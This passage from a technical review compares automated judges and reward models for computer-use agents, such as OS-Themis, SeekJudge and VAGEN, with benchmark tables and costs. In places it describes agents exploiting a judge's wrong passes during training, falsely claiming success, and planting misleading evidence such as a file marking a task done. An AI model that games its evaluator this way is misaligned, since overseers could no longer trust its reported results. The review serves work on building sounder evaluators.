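Training raised the 8B model's score on real attempts from 71.4% to 82.5%, but the 4B model gained only 1.6 points. An 8-billion-parameter model that comes close to much larger ones is useful as a reward model, because training an agent requires thousands of verdicts.

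### What pruning saves and what it loses

Song and colleagues trained the 4B model with each kind of pruning alone and with both together. The first row shows the same model trained on smaller images without any pruning. The memory and time figures are for training on 50-frame videos.

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Memory | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p, no pruning | 79.3% | 80.6% | 77.8% | – | – |
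| 720p, spatial pruning | 77.6% | 81.7% | 72.6% | about 56 GiB | 6.2 s |
| 720p, temporal pruning | 80.3% | 81.3% | 79.3% | about 68 GiB | 7.8 s |
| 720p, both | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% | about 49.5 GiB | 5.8 s |

Temporal pruning alone was the most accurate. Adding spatial pruning reduced memory by about 27% and time by about 26%, with only one or two fewer of the 789 videos judged correctly. Combining the two makes sense if memory is limited. The graphics processors in these experiments had 80 GB each, and full-size videos did not fit without pruning.

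Spatial pruning alone did worse than shrinking the images to 360p, even though it started with four times as many pixels. Song and colleagues suspect that it sometimes removes faint details that decide the outcome but keeps busy, irrelevant parts of a page, such as photographs. Losing messages that appear over blank areas could also contribute to the worse result. However, spatial pruning did no harm when combined with temporal pruning, so neither explanation is complete. Each result also seems to come from a single training run, so a gap of two or three points could partly reflect chance.

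The table has no row for full-size images without pruning, so we can't tell how much evidence pruning removes, only that the pruned videos worked slightly better than small ones. With more memory, someone could test this by training on shorter videos that fit at full size.

Pruning also does little to reduce evidence dilution. It removes pixels that haven't changed, but each of the 40 steps in the lamp purchase changes something, and most of those changes are correct and unimportant. The judge still has to give one new address more weight than all of them. WebJudge reduces dilution more because it discards many of the irrelevant steps and prompts the judge to check each key point.

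### Testing on data from the same sources

Song and colleagues kept the test videos out of the training data, so the judge could not have memorized them. But the test videos come from the same collections as the training data, which limits what a developer who wants to train a new agent can conclude from the 84.7%.

The group of real agent attempts covers only ten OSWorld tasks, with about 20 attempts at each. If the judge misunderstands one of these tasks, it may get most of the 20 verdicts wrong, so the results are much less certain than 200 attempts would suggest. The training data averages about 64 attempts per OSWorld task, and Song and colleagues don't say whether they removed all attempts at the ten test tasks. If they didn't, the judge may have learned what the correct result of each task looks like, which wouldn't help with a new task.

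Testing on data from the same sources as the training data also can't show how the judge handles unfamiliar software. The World State Model, for example, did much worse on *CUARewardBench* than in its developers' own tests. ExeVRM learned from far more programs and agents, so it may transfer better, but checking this would require a test on an independent benchmark.

The biggest open question is what happens when an agent trains against the judge. None of the people or agents in the test videos were optimizing for ExeVRM's approval. An agent rewarded by its verdicts will gradually find the kinds of failure that ExeVRM wrongly passes, as happened with the untrained judge in *OpenWebRL*. These failures may be rare in the test set or missing from it. Song and colleagues didn't train an agent with ExeVRM, and Xue and colleagues left the use of WebJudge as a reward model to future work.

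## Checking milestones and reviewing the verdict

WebJudge and ExeVRM shorten the recording, but a single model still gives one verdict on everything that remains. Li and colleagues also divide the judgment into smaller checks. Their judge, *OS-Themis*, first looks for milestones, the intermediate states an attempt must reach for the task to succeed. In a photo-taking task, for example, the agent has to reach the camera preview and then capture the picture. The judge can check each milestone from the screens just before and after one step, so it never has to search dozens of screens at once.

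### Four components

*OS-Themis* has four components, each with its own prompt, and all four can run on the same vision-language model. Below, capitalized "Judge" refers only to the fourth component.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | The instruction and a text history of the agent's actions and comments | Milestones, each with a step number, the change expected there and the reason it matters |
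| Verifier | One milestone, the screens before and after that step, and the text history so far | "Success", "failure" or "uncertain", with evidence and suggestions for further checks |
| Reviewer | The instruction and the text history | Possible problems, each with the evidence that would settle it |
| Judge | The instruction, the results of all checks and the text history | The verdict on the attempt |

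Only the Verifier sees screenshots. It is prompted to rely on them and to use the agent's comments only to understand what the agent intended. The Selector can choose more steps in response to the Verifier's results, for up to six rounds.

The Reviewer looks for missing milestones and lenient checks. It might notice that the agent never pressed "Save", or that a second click could have undone the first. The Selector and Verifier then investigate, and the Reviewer gets at most two rounds. Li and colleagues write that the Reviewer also receives the milestones and their results, but the published prompt has no field for them.

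In the worked example, an agent has to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in Markor, an Android text editor. It types "Hello, world!" with a lowercase w. The Selector picks four steps, but its last milestone repeats the agent's spelling instead of the user's, and the Verifier passes all four. If the Judge decides at this point, it accepts the attempt. The Reviewer then questions the capital letter, the cursor position and whether the agent saved the file. After another round of checks, the Judge correctly rejects the attempt.

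Xiong and colleagues later tested *OS-Themis* on what appears to be the same attempt, and this time *OS-Themis* wrongly passed it. Its output placed the new text on the first line, but the final screen showed the original sentence above the new text. A review therefore doesn't always catch the Verifier's errors in reading a screen.

### The lamp purchase in twelve calls

For the 40-step lamp purchase, a plausible run would look like this:

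| What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|
| The Selector picks four milestones | 1 |
| The Verifier confirms the lamp in the basket, the accepted code, the office address at step 25 and the completed order | 4 |
| The Selector asks for no further checks | 1 |
| The Reviewer asks whether the address survived the change of delivery option at step 31 | 1 |
| The Selector adds step 31 | 1 |
| The Verifier sees the office address before the step and the home address after it | 1 |
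| The Selector asks for no further checks | 1 |
| The Reviewer raises no new problem | 1 |
| The Judge rejects the attempt | 1 |

The five checks use ten images in total, with at most two in any call. The changed address is much easier to detect when the screens before and after step 31 are shown together than with WebJudge, which scores each screen alone.

But this only works if the Reviewer asks the right question. It isn't shown the page after step 31, and the text history records only that the agent chose faster delivery. If the Reviewer doesn't ask whether the page reset the address, the Judge gets four successful checks and will probably pass the attempt.

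Requirements that the agent ignored are also difficult to check, because every milestone belongs to a step. If the agent never entered the discount code, the check has no natural step to belong to, and the Selector or Reviewer has to detect the omission. An unwanted membership isn't a milestone either. The Reviewer could find the click that added it in the history, but its prompt directs it to problems that threaten the task's goal.

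### OGRBench

Li and colleagues built OmniGUIRewardBench (OGRBench) to test the method, using 1,409 recorded attempts on five platforms. The agents that made these attempts include several sizes of Qwen3-VL, UI-TARS and ScaleCUA, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels come from the original benchmarks' rule-based checks.

| Platform | Original benchmark | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
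| Ubuntu | OSWorld | 393 | 348 |
| Android | AndroidWorld | 98 | 90 |
| Windows | WindowsAgentArena | 94 | 119 |
| macOS | macOSArena | 16 | 61 |
| Web | WebArena-Lite-v2 | 99 | 91 |

More than half of the attempts come from OSWorld, so the overall score mostly reflects Ubuntu tasks. The macOS scores are easy to misread, because a judge that rejects every attempt is correct on 79% of the macOS ones.

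Li and colleagues tested eight models with three methods: the *DigiRL* procedure, which checks one screen at a time; the *ZeroGUI* judge, given the last two screens; and *OS-Themis*. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Judge model | One screen at a time | Last two screens | *OS-Themis* | Gain over two screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 75.4% | 79.3% | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 62.5% | 76.9% | 80.3% | 3.4 points |
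| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.6% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 79.6% | 88.0% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 63.5% | 75.9% | 85.2% | 9.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.3% | 51.5% | 71.5% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 6.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 78.1% | 86.2% | 8.1 points |
| Mean | 62.8% | 73.9% | 81.6% | 7.7 points |

*OS-Themis* was the most accurate method with every model. GPT-5-mini inflates the average gain because it rejected almost every attempt when it saw only two screens. Excluding GPT-5-mini, the average gain is 6.0 points. With Qwen3-VL-235B, *OS-Themis* recognised more successes than the two-screen judge (82% versus 71%) and accepted half as many failed attempts (6% versus 12%).

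In the Qwen3-VL family, the advantage shrinks slightly from 8 to 32 billion parameters and becomes large only at 235 billion, which partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that it grows with model size. They also upgraded one component at a time from the 8B to the 235B model. A larger Verifier or Judge raised accuracy by about three points, a larger Selector by about one, and a larger Reviewer not at all. Model size apparently matters most for reading the screens and weighing the results.

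### How much comes from seeing more screens?

*OS-Themis* uses evidence from the whole attempt, so its lead over a two-screen judge may not come from its milestones. Xiong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the *ZeroGUI* judge the last ten screens and limiting *OS-Themis* to ten as well. The results below are averages over eight judge models, only some of which were in the original test. AdaptRubric is Xiong and colleagues' own method.

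| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZeroGUI* prompt, last two screens | 79.1% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| *ZeroGUI* prompt, last ten screens | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| *OS-Themis*, ten screens | 82.7% | 88.0% | 75.5% |
| AdaptRubric, ten screens | 86.7% | 86.8% | 86.5% |

Going from two screens to ten raised the simple judge's accuracy by about six points. The true gain may be closer to seven, because one model has identical scores on every platform in the two-screen and ten-screen tables, probably through a copying error. With ten screens, the simple judge beat *OS-Themis* with six of the eight models. *OS-Themis* was more accurate with the other two, Qwen3-VL-235B (87.1% against 86.7%) and Qwen3.6-27B (89.7% against 85.0%).

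The ten-screen limit probably made little difference to *OS-Themis*, even though seven milestones can involve 14 different screens. Its scores with Qwen3-VL-8B, 32B and 235B were within a point of those in the original paper. Much of its original lead over the two-screen judge therefore seems to come from seeing more of the attempt.

That doesn't settle the question for long attempts. OGRBench attempts average about 20 steps, so the last ten screens cover roughly half of a typical attempt. In a 100-step attempt, they would cover only a tenth, and a decisive step would be much more likely to fall outside them.

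Splitting the work into stages did help in another comparison. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) tested judges on 500 attempts that people had checked, and chose WebJudge's three-stage method over the *ZeroGUI* judge, which agreed with people on 76.6% of the attempts.

### What each component contributes

Li and colleagues also removed or changed parts of *OS-Themis*, using Qwen3-VL-235B throughout. The false-positive rates and margins below are calculated from their precision and recall.

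| Version | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6% | 76 points |
| No Selector, every step checked | 79.7% | 88.9% | 22% | 67 points |
| No Verifier, milestones assumed reached | 77.2% | 90.1% | 26% | 64 points |
| No Reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 15% | 74 points |
| Reviewer as adviser instead of critic | 88.7% | 86.4% | 11% | 75 points |
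| No description of the expected change | 84.6% | 90.0% | 16% | 74 points |
| No Judge, every milestone must pass | 89.7% | 5.0% | less than 1% | 4 points |

Without the Verifier, no component checks the milestones against the screens, and the system passes about a quarter of failed attempts. The Reviewer mainly makes the system stricter: it prevents more than half of the false passes but also causes more successful attempts to be rejected, so the margin rises by only two points. Li and colleagues preferred a critic to an adviser because they consider false passes especially harmful in training.

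Most surprisingly, the system accepts only about 35 of the 700 successful attempts when the Judge is removed and every milestone has to pass. Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents can recover from imperfect steps. But a successful attempt can't have missed a necessary milestone, so either many of the milestones were unnecessary or the Verifier rejected steps that had worked.

The prompts make both likely. They tell the Selector to choose too many steps rather than too few, and the Verifier to answer "uncertain" when evidence is missing. Errors also compound across milestones. If every successful attempt had seven milestones and the Verifier passed each one independently 65% of the time, only about 5% of successes would pass all seven (0.65⁷).

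The Judge therefore has to decide which failed checks matter. It also reads the text history and a list of results that may be mostly successes, so evidence dilution can happen again at the last stage.

### Is it evidence dilution?

Removing the Selector raised the false-positive rate from 6% to 22%, which Li and colleagues attribute to evidence dilution. But that version also lacks the descriptions of the expected change, and removing only those raised the rate to 16%. The number of checks may therefore account for as little as six points of the increase.

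In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra evidence more directly. They selected 123 attempts whose outcome was clear from a single screenshot and always gave the judge that screenshot. They then added either more screenshots from the same attempt or meaningless images of the same size. The judge, CUAJudge, ran on Qwen3-VL-8B and received all its images in one prompt.

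When the judge saw more screenshots from the attempt, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge became more willing to pass an attempt, as evidence dilution predicts. The meaningless images did not lower the F1 score, so input length alone can't explain the decline.

This is the best evidence so far that irrelevant screens can mislead a judge even when it has the decisive one. But it comes from one small model, and a larger one might handle the added screenshots better. Some of those screenshots may also have been misleading rather than irrelevant.

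### Successful attempts that it rejects

*OS-Themis* did much worse on *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the web benchmark labelled by human experts. Li and colleagues report precision of 72% to 77% but recall of only 39% to 54%, depending on the model. With Qwen3-VL-235B, *OS-Themis* recognised 54.4% of successes, while the same model used as a single judge recognised 81.7%. The single judge was less precise (67.5% against 76.1%), but its margin was about 19 points larger.

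Li and colleagues give two reasons for the low recall. The first is that the benchmark contains many more failures than successes. That imbalance can't explain it, because recall depends only on the successful attempts.

The second reason is more convincing. Many successful attempts come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and record only its actions, without reasoning. The Selector, Reviewer and Judge see no screenshots, so without reasoning they have little to work with. If this explanation is right, *OS-Themis* depends heavily on the agent's own account, which can also contain false claims.

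The Judge's prompt may also lower recall. Under its rules, an answer fails if it contains extra information or small formatting errors, and the agent must submit it through a particular command. These rules suit labels from exact-match scripts, but human experts often accept a correct answer in a full sentence. Li and colleagues refined the prompts in response to errors in their experiments, but they don't test whether these rules lower recall.

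### Labels that inherit the scripts' errors

Some of the OGRBench labels may also be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran a judge based on OpenAI's Codex agent on the benchmark, and it disagreed with the label on 71 attempts. A person then reviewed these attempts without knowing which verdict came from which source, and sided with Codex on 48 of them.

At least 3.4% of the labels therefore seem wrong, assuming Codex judged all 1,409 attempts. The true share may be higher, because this check misses labels that Codex and the script both got wrong. A perfect judge would score below 97%, and gaps of one or two points between good judges mean little.

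For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 new attempts on four platforms and used human labels instead of script labels. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. In tests of 27 models as judges, the typical error was to accept a failed attempt that the agent claimed had succeeded. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screens. The best model scored below 70% on a subset of 284 hard cases. The tests didn't include *OS-Themis*, but the results are a reason to worry about it, because three of its four components read only the agent's account.

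### Cost

*OS-Themis* keeps each query focused but needs many queries. Li and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-VL-235B, it averages 7.0 milestones, 14.1 calls and about 165,000 prompt tokens per attempt. Reading all 21 screens of an average attempt once, at full size, would take about 42,000 tokens. Much of the extra input is repeated text, and caching reduces the computation it requires.

Judging an attempt took an average of 118 seconds, compared with about 3,420 seconds to collect a batch of attempts in 64 parallel environments. Judging runs while other attempts continue, so it adds little waiting time. Longer attempts require larger queries. Wan and colleagues found that the largest query for attempts with 52 screenshots was about 48,000 tokens, and they estimate that it would reach 128,000 tokens at around 160 screenshots.

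### Deciding first what success requires

AdaptRubric splits up the criteria instead of the recording. Xiong and colleagues divide tasks into eight categories, such as finding information, creating or editing something, and sending a message. Each category has a fixed rubric, a list of criteria and common mistakes. The method uses three model calls:

1. A model assigns the instruction to a category and retrieves its rubric.
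2. A model adds up to two checks based on explicit details in the instruction, or none if it can't find a reliable one.
3. A vision-language model gives the verdict from the combined criteria and up to ten screens, chosen from the start, the end and steps such as text entry or submission.

For the Markor note, the second call adds a check that the new text comes first, and AdaptRubric correctly rejects the attempt. For the lamp, the call could add checks for the discount code and the office address. Because these checks come from the instruction, they stay on the list even if the agent ignores a requirement. The method can still fail if the screens it selects leave out the reverted address.

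With Qwen3.5-122B, the full method judged 86.9% of OGRBench attempts correctly. Accuracy fell to 84.9% without the instruction-specific checks, 85.2% without the category rubric and 81.5% without either. The same model reached 84.8% with the *ZeroGUI* prompt and the last ten screens, so the full method beats a good general prompt by only about two points.

The Android results may also be slightly too favourable. Xiong and colleagues built their rubrics partly from 116 AndroidWorld attempts, and all of OGRBench's Android attempts also come from AndroidWorld.

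AdaptRubric is much cheaper than *OS-Themis*, though. These figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B with a ten-screen limit:

| Method | Accuracy | Calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OS-Themis* | 78.7% | 15.3 | 173,000 |
| *ZeroGUI* prompt with voting | 83.3% | 4.0 | 71,100 |
| *DigiRL* prompt, all ten screens in one query | 78.7% | 1.0 | 16,600 |
| AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 3.0 | 19,100 |

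The *DigiRL* result helps explain why it did poorly in Li and colleagues' test. With the same model, accuracy was 64.4% when the judge checked one screen at a time and stopped at the first yes. The stopping rule probably caused much of the loss in accuracy.

Several newer benchmarks judge every criterion separately. *Odysseys* (2026) has 200 long web tasks with 1,225 criteria, about six per task. Each query to the judge contains one criterion, the full list of actions and every screenshot. This procedure agreed with people better than a single verdict on the whole attempt, which matched the human label 75.2% of the time. *MyPCBench* (2026) adopts the same procedure.

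With three criteria for the lamp purchase, success on two of them can't hide a failure on the third. But each query contains all 41 screens, so the judge has to find the address among them. The three queries add up to 123 images. *MyPCBench* allows up to 100 screenshots and has 6.5 criteria per task on average, so a long attempt could require about 650 images.

The methods also differ in the evidence they rely on. The rubric judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) treats the agent's messages, actions and tool outputs as the main evidence and uses screenshots only to support them. The Verifier in *OS-Themis* follows the opposite rule. The rubric judge's approach makes sense when an agent works through commands whose results never appear on screen, but it also gives the agent's false claims more influence.

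In *DRACO* (2026), a model studies an attempt and then writes additional criteria, prioritizing those the attempt fails. A model could find an unwanted membership this way even though the instruction never mentioned one.

### Searching a written timeline

*SeekJudge* is a later alternative to choosing milestones from the agent's own account. Wan and colleagues first have a model compare the screens before and after every step and briefly describe what changed. A second query identifies what the agent clicked. Together, the answers form a text timeline of the attempt.

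Another component checks the timeline for missing evidence. For up to eight rounds, it can send a focused question about one screenshot to a separate model call, which answers from that image alone. It then scores the attempt on seven scales, such as progress and the reliability of the evidence, and a small statistical model converts those scores into a verdict.

For the lamp purchase, *SeekJudge* would compare the screens around step 31 even if nobody suspected a problem. The description might still mention only the changed delivery option. If it also mentioned the address, the next component could generate a question about the address line and get the answer from one full-size screenshot.

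Wan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, *SeekJudge-9B*, to perform all these roles. They also tested the method with Qwen3-VL-8B without further training. The false-positive rates and margins below are calculated from their results.

| Benchmark and judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRBench, *OS-Themis* with Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4% | 63.1% | 8% | 55 points |
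| OGRBench, *SeekJudge* with Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3% | 90.8% | 44% | 47 points |
| OGRBench, *SeekJudge-9B* | 85.3% | 85.0% | 14% | 71 points |
| *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, *OS-Themis* with Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% | 6% | 37 points |
| *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, *SeekJudge* with Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3% | 90.1% | 38% | 52 points |
| *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, *SeekJudge-9B* | 74.2% | 79.2% | 10% | 69 points |

Without training, *SeekJudge* separates successes from failures better than *OS-Themis* with a similarly small model on the web benchmark, but worse on OGRBench, where *SeekJudge* passes 44% of failures. With training, *SeekJudge* is clearly better on both. Its largest advantage is on the human-labelled benchmark, where *OS-Themis* misses most successes.

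Wan and colleagues fitted the small statistical model on labels from the test benchmarks, which could have inflated the results. When they scored each attempt with a version fitted without that attempt's label, F1 fell by less than one point on both benchmarks in the table.

A separate test with larger models suggests that the written descriptions of what changed matter more than the follow-up questions. On their own benchmark of 278 difficult attempts, Wan and colleagues saw F1 fall from 74.9 to 72.6 when they removed the questions, and to 67.1 when they also removed the descriptions.

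The timeline requires two calls per step, or 80 for the lamp purchase, but each call includes no more than two images. For a trajectory with 52 screenshots, the largest request was about 12,000 tokens, a quarter of the size of the largest *OS-Themis* request. *SeekJudge* can also write most of the timeline while the agent is still working.

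## Judges that inspect the environment themselves

ExeVRM, *SeekJudge* and the other judges described so far work from the recording, so they can't use evidence outside it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) lists attempts that look correct on every screen but fail the benchmark's script. In one, the agent types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. In others, it edits an image without exporting it, or adds a bookmark that the browser doesn't keep.

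A judge can also gather new evidence after the attempt. For the lamp purchase, it could open the shop's order history, click on the newest order and read the delivery address. The page shows the home address, so the attempt fails. The check takes about three clicks however long the attempt was, and the judge doesn't have to find the screen after step 31 among 40 others. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the name for judges that carry out checks and base their verdicts on the results.

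Athalye (2026), in *Grading agent rollouts in rubric-graded RL environments is itself a hard task*, argues that converting an agent's files or trajectory into text for a judge loses information and rules out more sophisticated criteria. For example, a spreadsheet pasted as plain values doesn't show whether a total is a formula or a number the agent typed in.

### Sending a second agent to look

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, divide the work between a general-purpose model, the reasoner, and a second agent that can operate the phone, the evaluator:

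1. The reasoner works out what a successful attempt would leave behind and writes a short probing task. For "Take one photo", the probing task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery.
2. When the policy has finished, the evaluator carries out the probing task on the same device, using at most as many steps as the policy did.
3. The evaluator condenses the policy's recording and its own into short claims, each citing the steps that support it.
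4. The reasoner discards claims about anything the evaluator itself caused, compares the rest and gives a verdict.

Checking a result is usually easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in 6.2 steps on average, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. The agent still failed a third of the probing tasks, so the judge still needs the recording.

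Averaged over three policies, *ProRe* judged 93.7% of attempts correctly, while the best judge that only read the recording reached 88.4%. The advantage was smaller on two other phone benchmarks, at 1.5 and 3 points. In a test with one policy, the gain came from rejecting more of the failed attempts. The published percentages fit 116 attempts, 61 of them successful. On those counts, the judge recognised 57 of the successes with or without probing, but probing reduced the number of failures it passed from nine to four.

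A *ProRe* verdict costs about $0.063, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for the reading judges. Dai and colleagues argue that *ProRe* still saves money if an attempt costs more than $0.78 to collect, because a more accurate judge needs fewer attempts to find 1,000 successful ones. But their calculation treats overall accuracy as recall. In the test above, probing left recall unchanged, so it would not have reduced the number of attempts needed, though fewer failed attempts would have been marked as successes. Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to choose among repeated attempts and left reinforcement learning to future work.

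### Reading first, probing if necessary

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, introduce VAGEN, which uses one model for the whole process and probes only when the recording doesn't settle the matter:

1. The judge reads the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the outcome is unclear, the judge opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
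3. If it is still unclear, the judge runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface itself.

The judge stops once it has enough evidence or has taken 30 steps. On phones, it has no shell or Python.

In one case, an agent had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" in Ubuntu. It clicked the switch, the menu closed, and the agent reported success. No screenshot showed whether the click had worked. VAGEN looked at two earlier screenshots, opened the menu and found the switch still off. It then confirmed this with several shell commands.

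Cui and colleagues tested the method on 361 OSWorld tasks with two policies, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every judge. The table shows recall and false-positive rates against human labels. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts: recall | False-positive rate | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
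| Last 15 screens | 88% | 25% | 79% | 11% |
| Last 15 screens, actions and comments | 90% | 24% | 77% | 11% |
| *ProRe* | 91% | 19% | 82% | 9% |
| VAGEN | 95% | 11% | 90% | 5% |

VAGEN has roughly half the false-positive rate of judges that only read the trajectory, and it recognizes more of the successful attempts. But attempts could run to 50 steps, so those judges often didn't see the beginning, and the comparison doesn't show how VAGEN would do against a judge with the full history.

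A better test of probing removes the tools for interacting with the environment but still lets the judge open any screenshot. This lowered agreement with OSWorld's scripts from 83.1% to 78.5% on Claude's attempts and from 85.0% to 79.2% on attempts by UI-TARS, a much weaker model, so probing adds about five points. Operating the interface mattered most. Removing that ability lowered agreement on Claude's attempts to 79.4%, while removing shell and Python lowered it only to 82.0%.

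VAGEN used an average of 17.4 steps, 11.9 images and about 1,200 output tokens to judge each of Claude's attempts. The judge that read the last 15 screens used 14.1 images and about 830 output tokens. The image counts probably understate VAGEN's relative compute use, since an agent normally sends much of its earlier context to the model again at every step.

Cui and colleagues also used VAGEN as the reward to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 generated tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when *ProRe* supplied the reward. One pass through these tasks requires 96,000 verdicts. VAGEN averaged 15 steps per verdict on this model before training, and at that rate one pass takes more than 1.4 million judging steps.

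### Learning when a probe is worthwhile

Two papers from October 2026 independently use the name *VeriCUA*. In one, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge reads the actions and the latest screenshots, writes three to five criteria and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. A separate agent, which they don't train, inspects the environment to check the unresolved ones, in at most two rounds of 15 steps.

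The judge's own reward depends on whether its verdict matches the script and whether it used a probe:

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Without probing | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| After probing | +0.7 | −0.3 |

A judge that reaches no verdict receives −1.0. If the judge would be right with probability p from the recording alone and with probability r after probing, its expected rewards are 1.7p − 0.7 and r − 0.3. Probing therefore pays when

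r > 1.7p − 0.4

If a probe would always settle the question (r = 1), the judge should probe whenever it is less than about 82% sure of its verdict. If probes lead to the right verdict only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to about 76%.

GRPO doesn't suit training these judges because it needs several judging attempts from the same end state. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and the judge's first probe can change it. Wang and colleagues instead make one judging attempt from each of several end states and compare those attempts.

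The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 82.0% of attempts, and on 74.1% when it couldn't probe. With the same base model, the *ZeroGUI* judge reached 71.5% and VAGEN only 65.3%. Probing can therefore do worse than reading when the model is too weak to plan its own checks. The comparison somewhat favours the trained judge, because a separate 35-billion-parameter model did its probing, while VAGEN used the small model for everything.

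Training the policy on the trained judge's verdicts produced a modest gain. Out of 280 tasks, the policy solved 123 at least once in four tries before training, 127 after training with *ZeroGUI*'s verdicts, and 132 after training with the trained judge's verdicts. But the judge requested a probe in only about 4% of its decisions during this training, so most of the difference probably comes from its training in reading recordings.

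### Read-only checks compared with fixed scripts

A probing judge and a rule-based check both read the end state. The judge has to find the lamp's order page itself, which is slower and can go wrong, but it doesn't need access to the shop's database or a check written in advance.

A judge that inspects the environment itself can also accept valid solutions that a script rejects. Cui and colleagues had two people review Claude's attempts that OSWorld's scripts had rejected, and both counted 34 of them as successes.

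The other *VeriCUA* paper (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with less freedom than a free-roaming agent but more than a script. On Android, the software saves a snapshot of the phone when the attempt ends. The judge explores the apps, folders and databases to find the relevant data, then writes a list of requirements and a set of small checks. It can build these checks only from approved read-only commands, such as reading a file or querying a database. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm that a requirement was met, but the judge needs two separate checks to conclude that it failed. If no requirement has failed but at least one is undecided, the judge abstains.

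They compared this judge with a last-screen judge and with a script that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the environment. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate, with abstentions counted as rejections. ScienceBoard consists of tasks in scientific software.

| Judge | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screen | 70% / 15% | 75% / 28% | 60% / 25% |
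| Generated script | 85% / 17% | 78% / 26% | 73% / 22% |
| Inspecting judge | 88% / 8% | 71% / 14% | 60% / 5% |

The inspecting judge passed far fewer failed attempts than the generated scripts, but outside AndroidWorld it also recognised fewer successes, partly because it abstained on 22% of OSWorld attempts and 30% of ScienceBoard attempts. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false passes on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's official scripts. Excluding those would lower its false-positive rate from 14% to about 5%.

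Exploring first seems to matter, since some generated scripts looked for data in the wrong place. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for programming tasks, where an agent explores the code before writing the criteria for grading a change. Scale Labs reports in its summary that results get much worse if the agent can't explore.

On AndroidWorld, access to stored data also let the inspecting judge decide 82% of attempts, up from 45% with the interface alone. With or without that access, it wrongly passed three of 41 failed attempts. A verdict took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, while writing and running a script took about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds.

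### What probing cannot settle

Some tasks leave no trace in the environment. If the user asks only for the price of a lamp, the shop looks the same whether or not the agent answers correctly, so the judge needs a record of the answer. If the user wants the agent to compare three shops before buying, the order page won't show whether it compared them. This is one reason to keep the recording. VAGEN's agreement with the scripts on Claude's attempts fell from 83.1% to 80.5% when it couldn't open earlier screenshots.

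The end state may also be ambiguous without a record of the starting point. An expense missing from a budgeting app might never have been there. Sun and colleagues therefore save the Android apps' data before the attempt as well. In one of their cases, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The other two judges passed the attempt, but the inspecting judge found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

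Other evidence disappears before the judge can inspect it, such as when a five-minute timer runs out, a website logs the user out, or a pop-up closes. The published tests largely avoid such cases. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, excludes search tasks that depend on fast-changing prices or ratings and desktop tasks with unstable screens. Wang and colleagues kept only attempts that had the same outcome in six replays and ended on nearly identical screens. Accuracy could be lower on live websites than in these tests. Even on the stable tasks in *AJ-Bench*, judges with tools averaged an F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than without tools.

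The agent being judged can also leave misleading evidence in the environment, such as a file that marks the task as complete. *StateAct* (2026) uses a final check that has access only to the instruction and the machine, not to the agent's account. The check must find the file or record that the instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that appears only in extra files the agent made.

A judge that inspects the environment can change the state it is checking. Opening an unread email marks it as read, and a judge that clicks "Save" while looking around may complete the task for the agent. *ProRe* discards claims about changes that the evaluator caused, but it doesn't undo the changes. VAGEN's read-only mode relies on instructions and a second model that screens the judge's actions. A fixed list of read-only commands is safer, but it requires access that the owner of a live website is unlikely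 to give.

A correct end state can also hide harm done along the way. The agent might send the office address to a stranger and then order the lamp correctly, and the order page would show no problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately disregard such harm in their prompt for judging recordings: "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter". Most rule-based checks also miss it. An unwanted membership is easier to catch because it remains in the account, but the judge would have to think to open the membership page.

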